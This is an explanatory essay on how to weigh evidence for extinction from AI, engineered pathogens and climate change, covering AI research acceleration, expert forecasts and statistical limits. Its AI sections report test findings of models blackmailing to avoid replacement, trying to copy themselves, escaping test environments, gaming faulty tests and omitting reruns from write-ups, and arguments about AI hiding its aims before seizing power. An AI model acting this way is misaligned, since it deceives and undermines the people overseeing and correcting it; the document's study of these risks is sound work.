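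Kelly Hong later tested six models on the everyday work of Epoch AI, the research group where Owen and Bye work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard expected of an employee, although the two models in the title lead the group's index of AI ability. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that most tests of AI as a researcher use narrow tasks with easily verified answers, so these tests may exaggerate its ability.

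Even so, AI seems to be speeding up the work of the people who build it. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining data from inside Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that since October 2025 the company has been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the previous year and a half. The estimate is rough. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

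This does not conflict with Epoch AI's results. An AI can write code and run experiments quickly while people still supply the best ideas.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much help the researchers must be getting. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. In Cotra's simple model, software progress depends equally on labour and on the computing power available for experiments:

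progress = labour^0.5 × computing power^0.5

AI improves through both better software and more computing power for training. Cotra therefore estimates that software progress must have sped up two- to threefold for overall progress to double. If computing power for experiments had grown no faster than before, labour would have to be worth four to nine times as much. Cotra settles on about ten times, because each discovery makes the next one harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12.

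The weak point is the assumption about computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers had become much more productive would buy more computing power for their experiments. Tadepalli uses a similar formula, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computing power. Doubling both inputs would double progress, but doubling labour alone would raise it by only 46%. Tadepalli concludes that AI itself accounts for less than half of the acceleration. That is plausible, but AI would still be one of the main causes.

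### Whether self-improvement would run away

The fastest route to superintelligence is an intelligence explosion, in which each improved AI helps to build the next. Whether this would happen depends on how quickly the work gets harder. Suppose the first improvement takes a year and each improvement doubles the speed of research. If each needs three times as much work as the one before, the second takes 1.5 years and the third 2.25, so progress slows down. If each needs only 1.5 times as much work, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven. An endless series of these improvements would take four years in total, although physical limits would stop it at some point.

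The philosopher David Thorstad expects something closer to the slow case. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that good ideas become harder to find, that the slowest part of a process limits the whole, and that huge increases in computing power have often produced only modest gains in ability. The history of computer chips supports the first point. Nicholas Bloom and other economists estimated that keeping chips improving at their usual rate took 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

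Cotra agrees that ideas get harder to find, but notes that AI labour can grow much faster than a human workforce. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the possible bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. A single doubling is very little to extrapolate from, since progress could double once and then level off. Still, the doubling shows that the obstacles Thorstad describes have not yet prevented AI from speeding up research.

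Carlsmith's argument does not depend on an intelligence explosion. AI could pass human ability over several decades and still end up with the wrong aims and too much power. But if Thorstad is right, the danger is smaller, because slower progress would give people more time to notice and correct failures.

### Whether AI has the aims its makers intend

Developers adjust billions of numbers in a model until it scores well on some measure, rather than writing its aims into it directly. The measure captures only part of what they want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a model trained to predict the next word, when the real purpose is to give accurate and helpful answers. According to the report, researchers cannot yet reliably train AI systems to behave as intended. Safety training can also fail in situations it did not cover. For example, a request in a language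 that is rare in the training data sometimes gets past a model's safeguards.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares base much of their case on this problem in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They compare training to evolution. Humans evolved a taste for sweetness, which led them to eat energy-rich food, but they later invented sweeteners that contain almost no energy. Similarly, an AI might acquire preferences that produce good behaviour in training but very different behaviour once it has more options. The comparison shows that rewarding a behaviour need not create the aim behind the reward. It is less convincing as a prediction, because developers can test a model and retrain it, whereas evolution had no intentions and could not check for mistakes.

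Tests have found bad behaviour. AI companies publish many of their own test results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 described a staged scenario in which the model worked as an office assistant. It read emails saying that another AI would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In 84% of runs the model threatened to reveal the affair, even when the emails said that the replacement shared its values.

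Instrumental convergence predicts this kind of behaviour, but the testers had deliberately left the model few other options, and it may have been imitating stories about blackmail in its training data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that models in controlled experiments have, "under specific circumstances", used blackmail, tried to preserve themselves and tried to copy themselves elsewhere. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and broken into other computer systems.

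Most rule-breaking is less dramatic. In the Epoch AI experiment, both models repeated almost identical training runs to get better scores through random variation. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up. Sol's write-up did not mention its reruns.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how such behaviour spreads between agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction. Its 17 experiments gave 20,111 agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so that correct code failed it. An agent could report the fault, or it could break its instructions and cheat by writing code designed only to pass.

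When agents running on one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. The share rose to 94% when a shared record showed that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work. Among agents who saw only honest work in the record, 4% cheated. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who saw them in the record still cheated.

Vaid also arranged agents in networks of 256, planted a single cheater in each and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share cheating after three more rounds was 12%, compared with 30% when they stayed silent.

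These results show that a clear instruction is not enough to control what an agent does, and that testing agents one at a time can miss problems that appear in groups. They are much weaker evidence that agents have hidden aims. When the instructions stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. Without that sentence, and with no teammates' work to look at, 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated. Many agents probably treated acceptance as permission. Cheating also depended heavily on what the agents could see. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents who had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, 39% cheated. In the networks, all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule on the second problem.

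Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This suggests that training can prevent the behaviour, though Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model.

Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of deception, self-preservation and other properties that could lead to a loss of control. They judged that the overall evidence made a loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating of the quality of the evidence rather than a probability. The evidence on deception was the broadest, but no study showed convincingly that its findings would hold outside the laboratory. The verdict is cautious, even though some of the team are based at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. The assessment covers models released up to the middle of 2025, so some of it is already out of date.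 For example, they found it "weakly implausible" that models understood their own situation, while the Singapore Consensus reports that models can now often detect when somebody is testing them.

That ability makes good test results harder to interpret. A model with harmless aims and a model that behaves well only because people are watching could pass the same tests. Carlsmith describes an AI that behaves well for years after its release because seizing power is not yet worth the risk. But good behaviour cannot count as evidence of bad aims either, because then no test result could count against the argument. Researchers would need to see what happens inside a model to tell the two kinds of model apart, and their methods for doing so are still unreliable.

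### Whether people could take the power back

Experiments can measure what present AI systems can do and how often they misbehave. But no present system could hold power against determined human opposition, so researchers can test only some of the abilities an AI would need to do so, such as persuading people or copying itself to other computers. The results so far are limited. Uuk and colleagues found only two studies of self-copying that met their criteria, and the two had conflicting results.

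Carlsmith lists several ways for an AI to gain power. It could earn or steal money, hire or deceive human workers, influence politics and develop new technology. Copies of it might also cooperate more closely than any group of people. But Carlsmith expects many AI systems to fail in smaller ways first, which would prompt recalls, laws and international agreements, much as nuclear accidents led several countries to cut back on nuclear power. These responses could fail if AI improved too quickly, if careless companies outcompeted careful ones, or if the systems hid their aims until people could no longer stop them.

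Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, are more confident that people will stay in control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change how they work. They also distinguish an AI's capability from its power, which depends on what people allow it to do. A company would not normally put an AI in charge of something important until it had proved reliable in less important work. Even a badly aligned system would face audits, restricted access and automatic cut-offs.

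Yudkowsky and Soares think that such safeguards would fail against a superintelligence, which could behave perfectly until it no longer needed anyone's permission. People usually make technology safe by learning from accidents, but the first serious accident with a superintelligence could end humanity. They do not claim to know how the AI would win. They compare the situation to a game against a top chess program, in which a spectator can predict that the program will win without knowing what moves it will make.

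The chess comparison is fair about prediction but leaves out the starting position. Even the best chess program cannot win if it starts with only a king, and an AI would start with whatever access people had given it. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that this access matters as much as intelligence. RAND's study of the means of extinction supports a similar view, since the attacker it considered had to control weapons, factories or other physical systems.

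Their account of slow adoption fits hospitals and power companies better than it fits AI companies. Anthropic already uses its most advanced models to help build their successors, and METR's findings suggest that this has changed the pace of Anthropic's work within about a year. A model with hidden aims could try to influence the training of the next one long before most of the economy had adopted AI. It would still have to go from influencing software to controlling the physical world, and nobody has shown in detail how it would do that while people were trying to stop it. For now, the danger seems small. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July 2026 models was low.

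### From losing control to extinction

An AI that had taken power would not necessarily kill anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that it would, mainly because people would be in the way of its plans for the Earth's land and materials. They think it might also run so much machinery that the waste heat made the planet uninhabitable, or kill people early on to stop them building a rival superintelligence. Carlsmith agrees that an AI might find it useful to destroy people who threatened its plans or competed for resources, but also suggests that training might remove its willingness to harm people directly even if it failed to remove the tendency to seek power.

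Experiments can show how a present system treats people who are able to switch it off, but not how a far more capable system would treat people who could not. Evidence of rapid progress does not show this either. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, responded to METR's measurements of how fast AI was improving by predicting that self-improvement on this timescale would probably kill everyone. The speed of improvement affects when a superintelligence might arrive, but not what it would do to people.

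Whether anyone survived would depend on the AI's exact aims. Keeping a few thousand people alive would take very little of a superintelligence's resources, so even a slight concern for human life might be enough to save the species. An AI with no such concern would have no reason to use any resources that way.

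## What counts as evidence for an event that has never happened

Nobody can estimate the chance of human extinction by counting past cases, because there are none. But there can still be good evidence about an unprecedented event. NASA had never lost a space shuttle when *Challenger* broke up in 1986, yet engineers had warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals in its booster rockets fail. *Big bang, low bar* argues that the engineers had no large trials to draw on either, so AI researchers who lack statistics about AI disasters differ from them only in degree. That difference matters because the engineers could examine seals damaged on earlier flights, while AI researchers have no comparable evidence of partial failures in superintelligent AI.

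### Four tests for a claim about extinction

An extinction claim is scientific to the extent that it has a stated mechanism, some possible observation would count against it, others can repeat the methods behind it, and its supporters have revised it when the evidence changed.

Without a mechanism, there is no reason to fear an action more than its opposite. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives the example of dropping a pencil, which might conceivably destroy the world, but so might not dropping it, and the two fears cancel out. It also matters that some observations could count against a claim, because a claim that fits every observation gives no guidance about what to expect. These need not be observations of extinction, since a claim can fail at an earlier step. Repeating the work is the best way to catch mistakes, and it matters more than usual here because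 nobody can wait for the outcome to expose them. A record of revision shows that people act on the results of these checks. It is the weakest of the tests, because a new claim has had little time to change and people can also revise a claim merely to protect it.

A claim can pass all four tests and still be false. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. The calculation had a clear mechanism and anyone could repeat it, but nobody then knew about radioactivity, and the answer was more than a hundred times too low. A true claim can also fail the tests, because they measure how easily researchers could discover that they were wrong, not how likely the event is.

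| | Climate change | Synthetic biology | Superintelligent AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated mechanism | Detailed for warming, sketchy for the deaths of the last survivors | Detailed for infection, less so for worldwide spread | Clear on why an AI might seek power, vague on how it would win |
| Observations that could count against it | Many for warming, few for social collapse | Several safe laboratory tests, mostly not yet done | Some for present systems, hardly any for a superintelligence |
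| Methods others can repeat | Strong | Good for models and harmless parts, poor for dangerous agents | Good for published experiments, poor for company data |
| Record of revision | Long | Short but encouraging | Mixed |

Of the three risks, climate change has the best evidence, because many teams run their own models and compare them with measurements. They also drop assumptions that no longer fit, as they did with the highest emissions scenario. But these checks apply to the physics, not to the step from billions of deaths to extinction.

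The two groups that disagree about whether mirror bacteria could spread accept the same mathematics, so measuring death rates could largely settle the matter. Some of the scientists who now warn against making such bacteria once hoped to make them, and gave up that research goal when they changed their view. Work on engineered pathogens is harder for others to repeat, because publishing the full method would give anyone instructions for making one.

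Other researchers can rerun published experiments on AI agents, at least until a company withdraws the model. They cannot check METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration in the same way, because much of the evidence is secret. Some people have changed their estimates of the risk, as Carlsmith did, while critics accuse others of fitting every new result to an old conclusion.

### What survival tells us

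The human species has survived for a long time, which is evidence that natural dangers seldom kill everyone. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used this to limit the risk from all natural causes together, including any that nobody has thought of. If the yearly risk μ is constant, the chance of surviving for t years is:

P(survival) = e^(−μt)

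With a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, the chance of lasting 200,000 years would be e^(−20), or about 1 in 485 million. *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least that long, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. To find an upper limit, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues asked how high the risk would have to be to make survival a one-in-ten event, and then a one-in-a-million event. For the 2 million years since the genus *Homo* appeared, the one-in-ten calculation is:

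μ = ln(10) / 2,000,000 = 0.00000115, or about 1 in 870,000 per year

| Record of survival | Yearly risk that makes survival a 1 in 10 event | Yearly risk that makes it a 1 in 1,000,000 event |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (*Homo sapiens*, Ethiopian fossils) | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years (*Homo sapiens*, Moroccan fossil) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years (genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

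The limit of 1 in 870,000 is the least secure of these. Several species of *Homo* died out during those 2 million years, so the lineage's survival does not show that each species in it was safe. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also compared their limits with the fossil record of mammals. The highest estimate they cite is 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, or a yearly risk of 1 in 560,000 for each species. That is well below 1 in 14,000 but slightly above 1 in 870,000. People are more numerous and widespread than most mammals, so the tighter limit may still be right, but the comparison does not confirm it.

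Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophes, objected in 2023 that natural hazards now strike a very different population. Our ancestors found their own food, whereas most people today depend on farms, power grids and trade that an eruption or a solar storm could disrupt. Civilization has existed for only about 10,000 years, so a 200,000-year record is little evidence of whether it would survive. The objection is strong for collapse but weaker for extinction, because people now live on every continent and some still feed themselves. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had partly anticipated it, calculating that for a natural disease to pose a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 1,000, modern conditions would have to have made it at least 14 times as dangerous.

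The limit covers only dangers that have stayed constant or declined, so it gives almost no information about new technology. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. By the one-in-ten standard, surviving that long rules out only yearly risks above about 1 in 35. Mirror bacteria and superintelligent AI have never existed, so t is zero and every level of risk fits the record equally well. No human has lived in a world 4°C warmer than the preindustrial one, either. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones, but acknowledge that this conclusion relies far more on speculation. In one illustration, they combine John F. Kennedy's guess about the odds of nuclear war in 1962 with an assumption that one nuclear war in a thousand would end humanity.

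### Whether survivors see a misleading record

Only the inhabitants of a surviving planet can study its history. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) argues that this makes a long record of survival falsely reassuring. Even if a cosmic disaster typically sterilised a region of space every 10,000 years, any observers would still find that their planet had escaped. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) extends the point to asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars, and concludes that their observed frequencies systematically understate the danger.

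Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how far this survivorship bias could distort their limits by modelling how long a species takes to become able to study its own past. If that ability arises by chance in a single step, the bias weakens the limits by less than a factor of two, however slow the step usually is. This is because in a very dangerous world, the few species that developed science would mostly have done so quickly and would have short histories. A long history is therefore still evidence of safety. The bias becomes severe only if science almost always takes close to 200,000 years to develop. The researchers find this implausible, partly because some African communities were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

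Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, denies that the bias exists. Suppose a researcher seeks out ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is no evidence for the diet, because the researcher chose people who were still alive. But if the researcher had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them reached 100, that would be good evidence. Thomas thinks humanity's survival is more like the second study. Nobody selected our planet because it had survived, so our survival still counts as evidence about the risk, even though we could not have observed our own extinction.

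Thomas applies the same reasoning to disasters that only sometimes kill everyone. If k eruptions occurred over n generations and life survived each with probability q, the chance of that history is proportional to:

P^k × (1 − P)^(n−k) × q^k

Here P is the chance of an eruption in each generation. The best estimate of P is still the observed frequency, k/n, because the survival term, q^k, does not contain P. This argument is convincing if people may count their own existence as evidence, which is the point of disagreement. For natural risks, the disagreement matters little in practice, since even the correction that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues prefer changes little.

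We could not have observed our own extinction, but we can observe other planets. Tegmark and Bostrom point out that no other planet in the solar system has collapsed into a black hole, and that we would be here to notice if one had. For disasters that would destroy everything at the speed of light, they reasoned that if these were common, most observers would live on planets that formed earlier than ours. From the Earth's age, they derived a limit of about one such disaster per billion years. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* argues that the date of the Earth's formation cannot give a general limit on planetary catastrophes. In any case, Tegmark and Bostrom exclude engineered microorganisms and other dangers that arise only with new technology.

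### Models, analogues and experiments on parts

When there is no record of an event, researchers can use known physical laws to calculate what would happen under conditions nobody has seen. These physical models are the main evidence about extreme warming. They can be badly wrong even when the theory is sound. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to release 4 to 8 megatons of energy, but it released 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The physicists' model had left out the reactions of one form of lithium, which supplied most of the extra energy.

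Analogues are events that resemble the feared one. When people worried that particle colliders might destroy the Earth, physicists replied that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. But a dangerous particle made by a cosmic ray would probably fly off at high speed, while one made in a collider might be slow enough to stay. Physicists then had to find a closer analogue, such as very dense stars, which would stop even the fast particles. The analogues for climate change, synthetic biology and superintelligent AI, such as past mass extinctions, the Australian rabbit virus and human evolution respectively, differ more from the feared events.

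Experiments on parts of a system give firmer results, but only about those parts. The whole system may behave differently, so the experiments can overstate or understate the risk. Tests of isolated mirror proteins may exaggerate the danger of a whole mirror bacterium, while tests of single AI agents understated the cheating that appeared in groups.

Sometimes researchers have no data, only argument. Reasoning about instrumental convergence, for example, can show that a danger is coherent and suggest where to look for it, but it cannot show how often real systems behave as the argument predicts.

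### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose a safety report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues point out that this is only the probability if the report's argument is sound. The full probability is:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is wrong, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. Then:

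P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The probability is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so adding decimal places to the original calculation would make no difference. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist speaking at Oxford put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰, but no human reasoning is reliable enough to support a number that small.

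A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious mistake is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical analysis suggesting that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received close scrutiny. Careful experts also make mistakes. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, including Ord, give a survival chance of 1 in 200 million, but their own formula gives 1 in 485 million. That mistake is harmless, but an argument with many steps has many places for a harmful one. A safety case for an earlier American collider had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument would be about 0.3%, far above the calculated risk of two in a billion per year.

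The method's main weakness is that the probability of catastrophe if the argument fails is usually a guess. In the example, lowering it from one in a thousand to one in a million would reduce the total to about two in a billion. Ord and colleagues admit they have very little idea what the value should be for the Large Hadron Collider. The formula is therefore more useful for showing that a tiny estimate is unreliable than for producing a better one. Independent arguments strengthen a safety case because all of them would have to be wrong for it to fail. The later safety case for the collider made three arguments: black holes would evaporate; any stable ones would stay electrically charged and so would already be known to be harmless; and old, dense stars could not have survived if black holes grew quickly.

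Doubt about an argument also lowers very high estimates. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an argument implies a 95% chance that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. If there is a 50% chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk is only 5% if it is, the overall risk is 50%. Ord's failure to find a way for warming to kill everyone likewise makes direct extinction unlikely but doesn't rule it out, because his analysis could be flawed too.

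### When the decisive experiment is the danger

The surest way to find out whether mirror bacteria would spread is to release some, but that could cause the disaster the test is meant to assess. Engineered pathogens pose the same problem. Yudkowsky and Soares believe AI does too, because safety methods tested on weak systems would have to work "on the first try" on a superintelligence. People are already changing the climate of the only planet they have, but slowly enough to learn from the effects as they appear.

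Researchers can approach the danger in stages. Immunologists, for example, can test mirror molecules without making a mirror cell. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that AI will also pass through many intermediate stages. They compare an AI at such a stage to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which could not take over the world. People could still find and fix faults at that point. The argument depends on faults appearing early, so it is weak if an AI hides its aims until it expects to win.

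### Whether ordinary science suits the subject

Researchers also have to think of the right dangers to test, and the philosopher Adrian Currie argues in a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk* (Beard and Hobson, 2024) that scientific careers discourage this. Currie distinguishes "cold" searches, which work through ideas close to those already tried, from "hot" searches, which jump to distant ones. Peer reviewers tend to fund projects with predictable results. The head of a large laboratory who pursues a strange idea risks the careers of everyone who works there. Young scientists also have good reason to avoid such risks, since only three or four in every hundred British PhD students will get a permanent university post.

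Currie thinks that cold searches, which stay close to established work, suit much of science but not the study of existential risk, because the events are unprecedented, the systems involved are interconnected, and nobody knows whether the list of dangers is complete. Currie suggests learning from palaeontologists, who also work with fragmentary evidence and combine whatever methods they can. The example of mirror bacteria supports this argument, since the danger became clear only when people asked questions across several disciplines.

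Hot searches are better at identifying possible dangers than at ruling them out. Deciding whether a mirror cell could outgrow its rivals, for example, will take years of repetitive measurement. Incentives also do not always favour caution, because alarming results attract attention and researchers who study catastrophes have some interest in finding them. In another chapter of Beard and Hobson, S. J. Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox review the methods for putting numbers on such risks. They find that none is perfect and ask researchers to apply them more rigorously and openly.

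### The charge that nobody could prove the claim wrong

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who run an AI company, accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of holding a theory that no evidence could refute. They ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about the systems that come before a hostile superintelligence, not for the superintelligence itself as proof. Yudkowsky and Soares cite cases of AI models blackmailing, cheating and flattering users as evidence of "alien drives", but Barnett and colleagues reply that people do all these things. When a chatbot behaves well, Yudkowsky and Soares count this as weak evidence, because its makers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this reasoning to suspecting that a colleague who brings in homemade cookies plans to poison everyone.

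The complaint is largely justified, although the comparison is not quite fair because nobody repeatedly trained the colleague to appear generous. If bad behaviour supports a theory and good behaviour hardly counts against it, observations of behaviour can only strengthen the theory.

Defenders of the theory reply that a claim can be true even if it is impossible to check in advance, and that optimistic forecasts are just as untestable. Suppose two people agree that AI will grow more capable and behave well until it is able to seize power, and disagree only about what happens next. No earlier observation could show which of them is right. The argument is logically correct, and it means that the lack of a test is no reason to assume safety, but it does not justify the confidence of a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

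The charge is also weaker against the separate steps of the argument. Instrumental convergence predicts that capable agents will tend to resist shutdown across many different goals, and experiments could find that they do not. Barnett and colleagues predict that developers will keep making AI safer by finding and fixing faults. A run of faults that nobody could fix would count against that prediction. Before the next generation of models appears, both sides could make the dispute more scientific by writing down which results would change their minds.

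## Expert estimates of the probability of extinction

Hadshar collected published estimates of the probability that AI will cause extinction for the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to make better forecasts. The estimates range from 1 in 10 to 1 in 200,000. They are judgements, and they depend heavily on who gives them and how the question is worded.

### What a probability of extinction means

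A probability of extinction usually expresses how confident somebody is that humanity will die out. A coin's 50% chance of landing heads describes what happens over many tosses, but humanity can die out only once. A person who puts the probability at 1 in 10 is as confident of extinction as of drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten.

It is easy to check the confidence of people who make many forecasts about ordinary events. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of a hundred different events, about ten of them should happen. Extinction allows no such check. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3% and another puts it at 0.38%. If humanity survives, the first person gave that outcome a probability of 97% and the second gave it 99.62%, so survival favours the second by a factor of only:

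0.9962 / 0.97 = 1.03

If humanity does not survive, nobody will be left to compare them.

### Ord's table

The best-known estimates are Toby Ord's. In *The Precipice*, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 from climate change and 1 in 6 from all causes. These figures include permanent collapse and permanent dictatorship as well as extinction. Ord warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low. Errors of that size would still leave AI well above climate change, but the error margin is also Ord's own judgement.

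Ezra Karger, an economist and research director at the Forecasting Research Institute, said in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that many people cite Ord's table although it gives the forecasts of one person who is not a specialist in every risk it covers. In a 2024 lecture, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said that the risk from climate change had fallen, because very high emissions looked less likely and scientists had narrowed the range for climate sensitivity. He described how the risks had changed but did not give a new table.

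### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock wanted to know whether other people would give similar figures. Their institute ran a forecasting tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 80 experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological risk, and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts over periods of up to about two years.

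The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, the organisers merged these into mixed teams, and in the fourth, each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants also explained their reasoning, and wrote more than five million words in total.

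The organisers wanted to reward participants well before 2100, so they used "reciprocal scoring" for questions about the years after 2030. Participants predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and the most accurate earned rewards. The organisers also paid cash prizes to those whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful. Reciprocal scoring gives people a reason to think hard, but it rewards knowledge of other people's opinions. The best scorers gave lower estimates of the probability of extinction, which would be reassuring if skill at predicting opinions carried over to predicting events. However, the superforecasters scored well mainly because they were good at predicting each other, and Hadshar notes that they are a fairly small group who have often discussed forecasts together.

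The tournament counted it as extinction if fewer than 5,000 people remained alive, and as a catastrophe if more than a tenth of humanity died within five years. The median answers for 2100 appear in Hadshar's account, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and in the report on biology by Williams, *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

| Cause | Extinction: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Catastrophe: superforecasters |
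|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 0.38% | 12% | 2.13% |
| Engineered pathogens | 1% | 0.01% | 3% | 0.8% |
| Climate change | no question | no question | no question | no question |
| All causes | 6% | 1% | 20% | 9% |

The experts in the first two rows are specialists in that danger, and those in the last row are all the experts together.

The figures for pathogens are the least reliable. The organisers feared that open discussion might give somebody ideas for an attack, so they asked about extinction and catastrophe from pathogens only in separate surveys before and after the main tournament, and did not ask for reasons. There were 14 biological specialists, eight of them graduate students, and only seven answered the second survey. The expert estimate of 1% is the median of those seven answers, which means it is one person's answer.

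There are no figures for climate change because the organisers did not ask about extinction or catastrophe caused by warming. The human-caused dangers they asked about were AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens. Their climate questions were about temperatures and clean technology, and the two groups largely agreed on how much the world would warm, as *The Extinction Tournament* on the blog Astral Codex Ten points out. Participants who thought warming might kill everyone could include that risk only in their estimate of the total risk of extinction.

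Dividing the chance of extinction by the chance of catastrophe gives a rough idea of how likely each group thought it was that a catastrophe would leave almost no survivors. For AI, this comes to 25% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. They disagreed mainly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe at all. For engineered pathogens, the experts' figure is 33% and the superforecasters' is just over 1%, so most of the disagreement was about survival. The superforecasters' view fits the history of epidemics better. (These are ratios of medians, so no individual necessarily held either view.)

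### Why the groups did not converge

Few participants changed their minds over four months of argument. The AI specialists' median estimate of the probability of extinction by AI fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap narrowed from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the specialists' estimate was still about eight times as high. Karger is not sure that persuasion caused even this much change, since news about AI safety may have reassured some of the experts.

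Both groups had records to work from when estimating the chance of extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, and both put it at about 0.004%. They disagreed about events with no precedent, where the same evidence left more room for different starting assumptions.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely when no result could embarrass them. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried others were. The explanation is plausible, but the pattern of forecasts does not prove it, because someone who expects AI to behave well until it can seize power would also make extreme forecasts only for the distant future.

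Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, complained that the format spread the discussion over 59 questions and that none of the experts he met seemed to know much about machine learning. Karger saw one expert cite Ord to defend a forecast, and a superforecaster reply that this was just one philosopher's opinion.

Recruitment may have widened the gap between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes existential risk unusually seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. But three superforecasters told Karger they declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong, so those who did take part may have been more worried than superforecasters in general.

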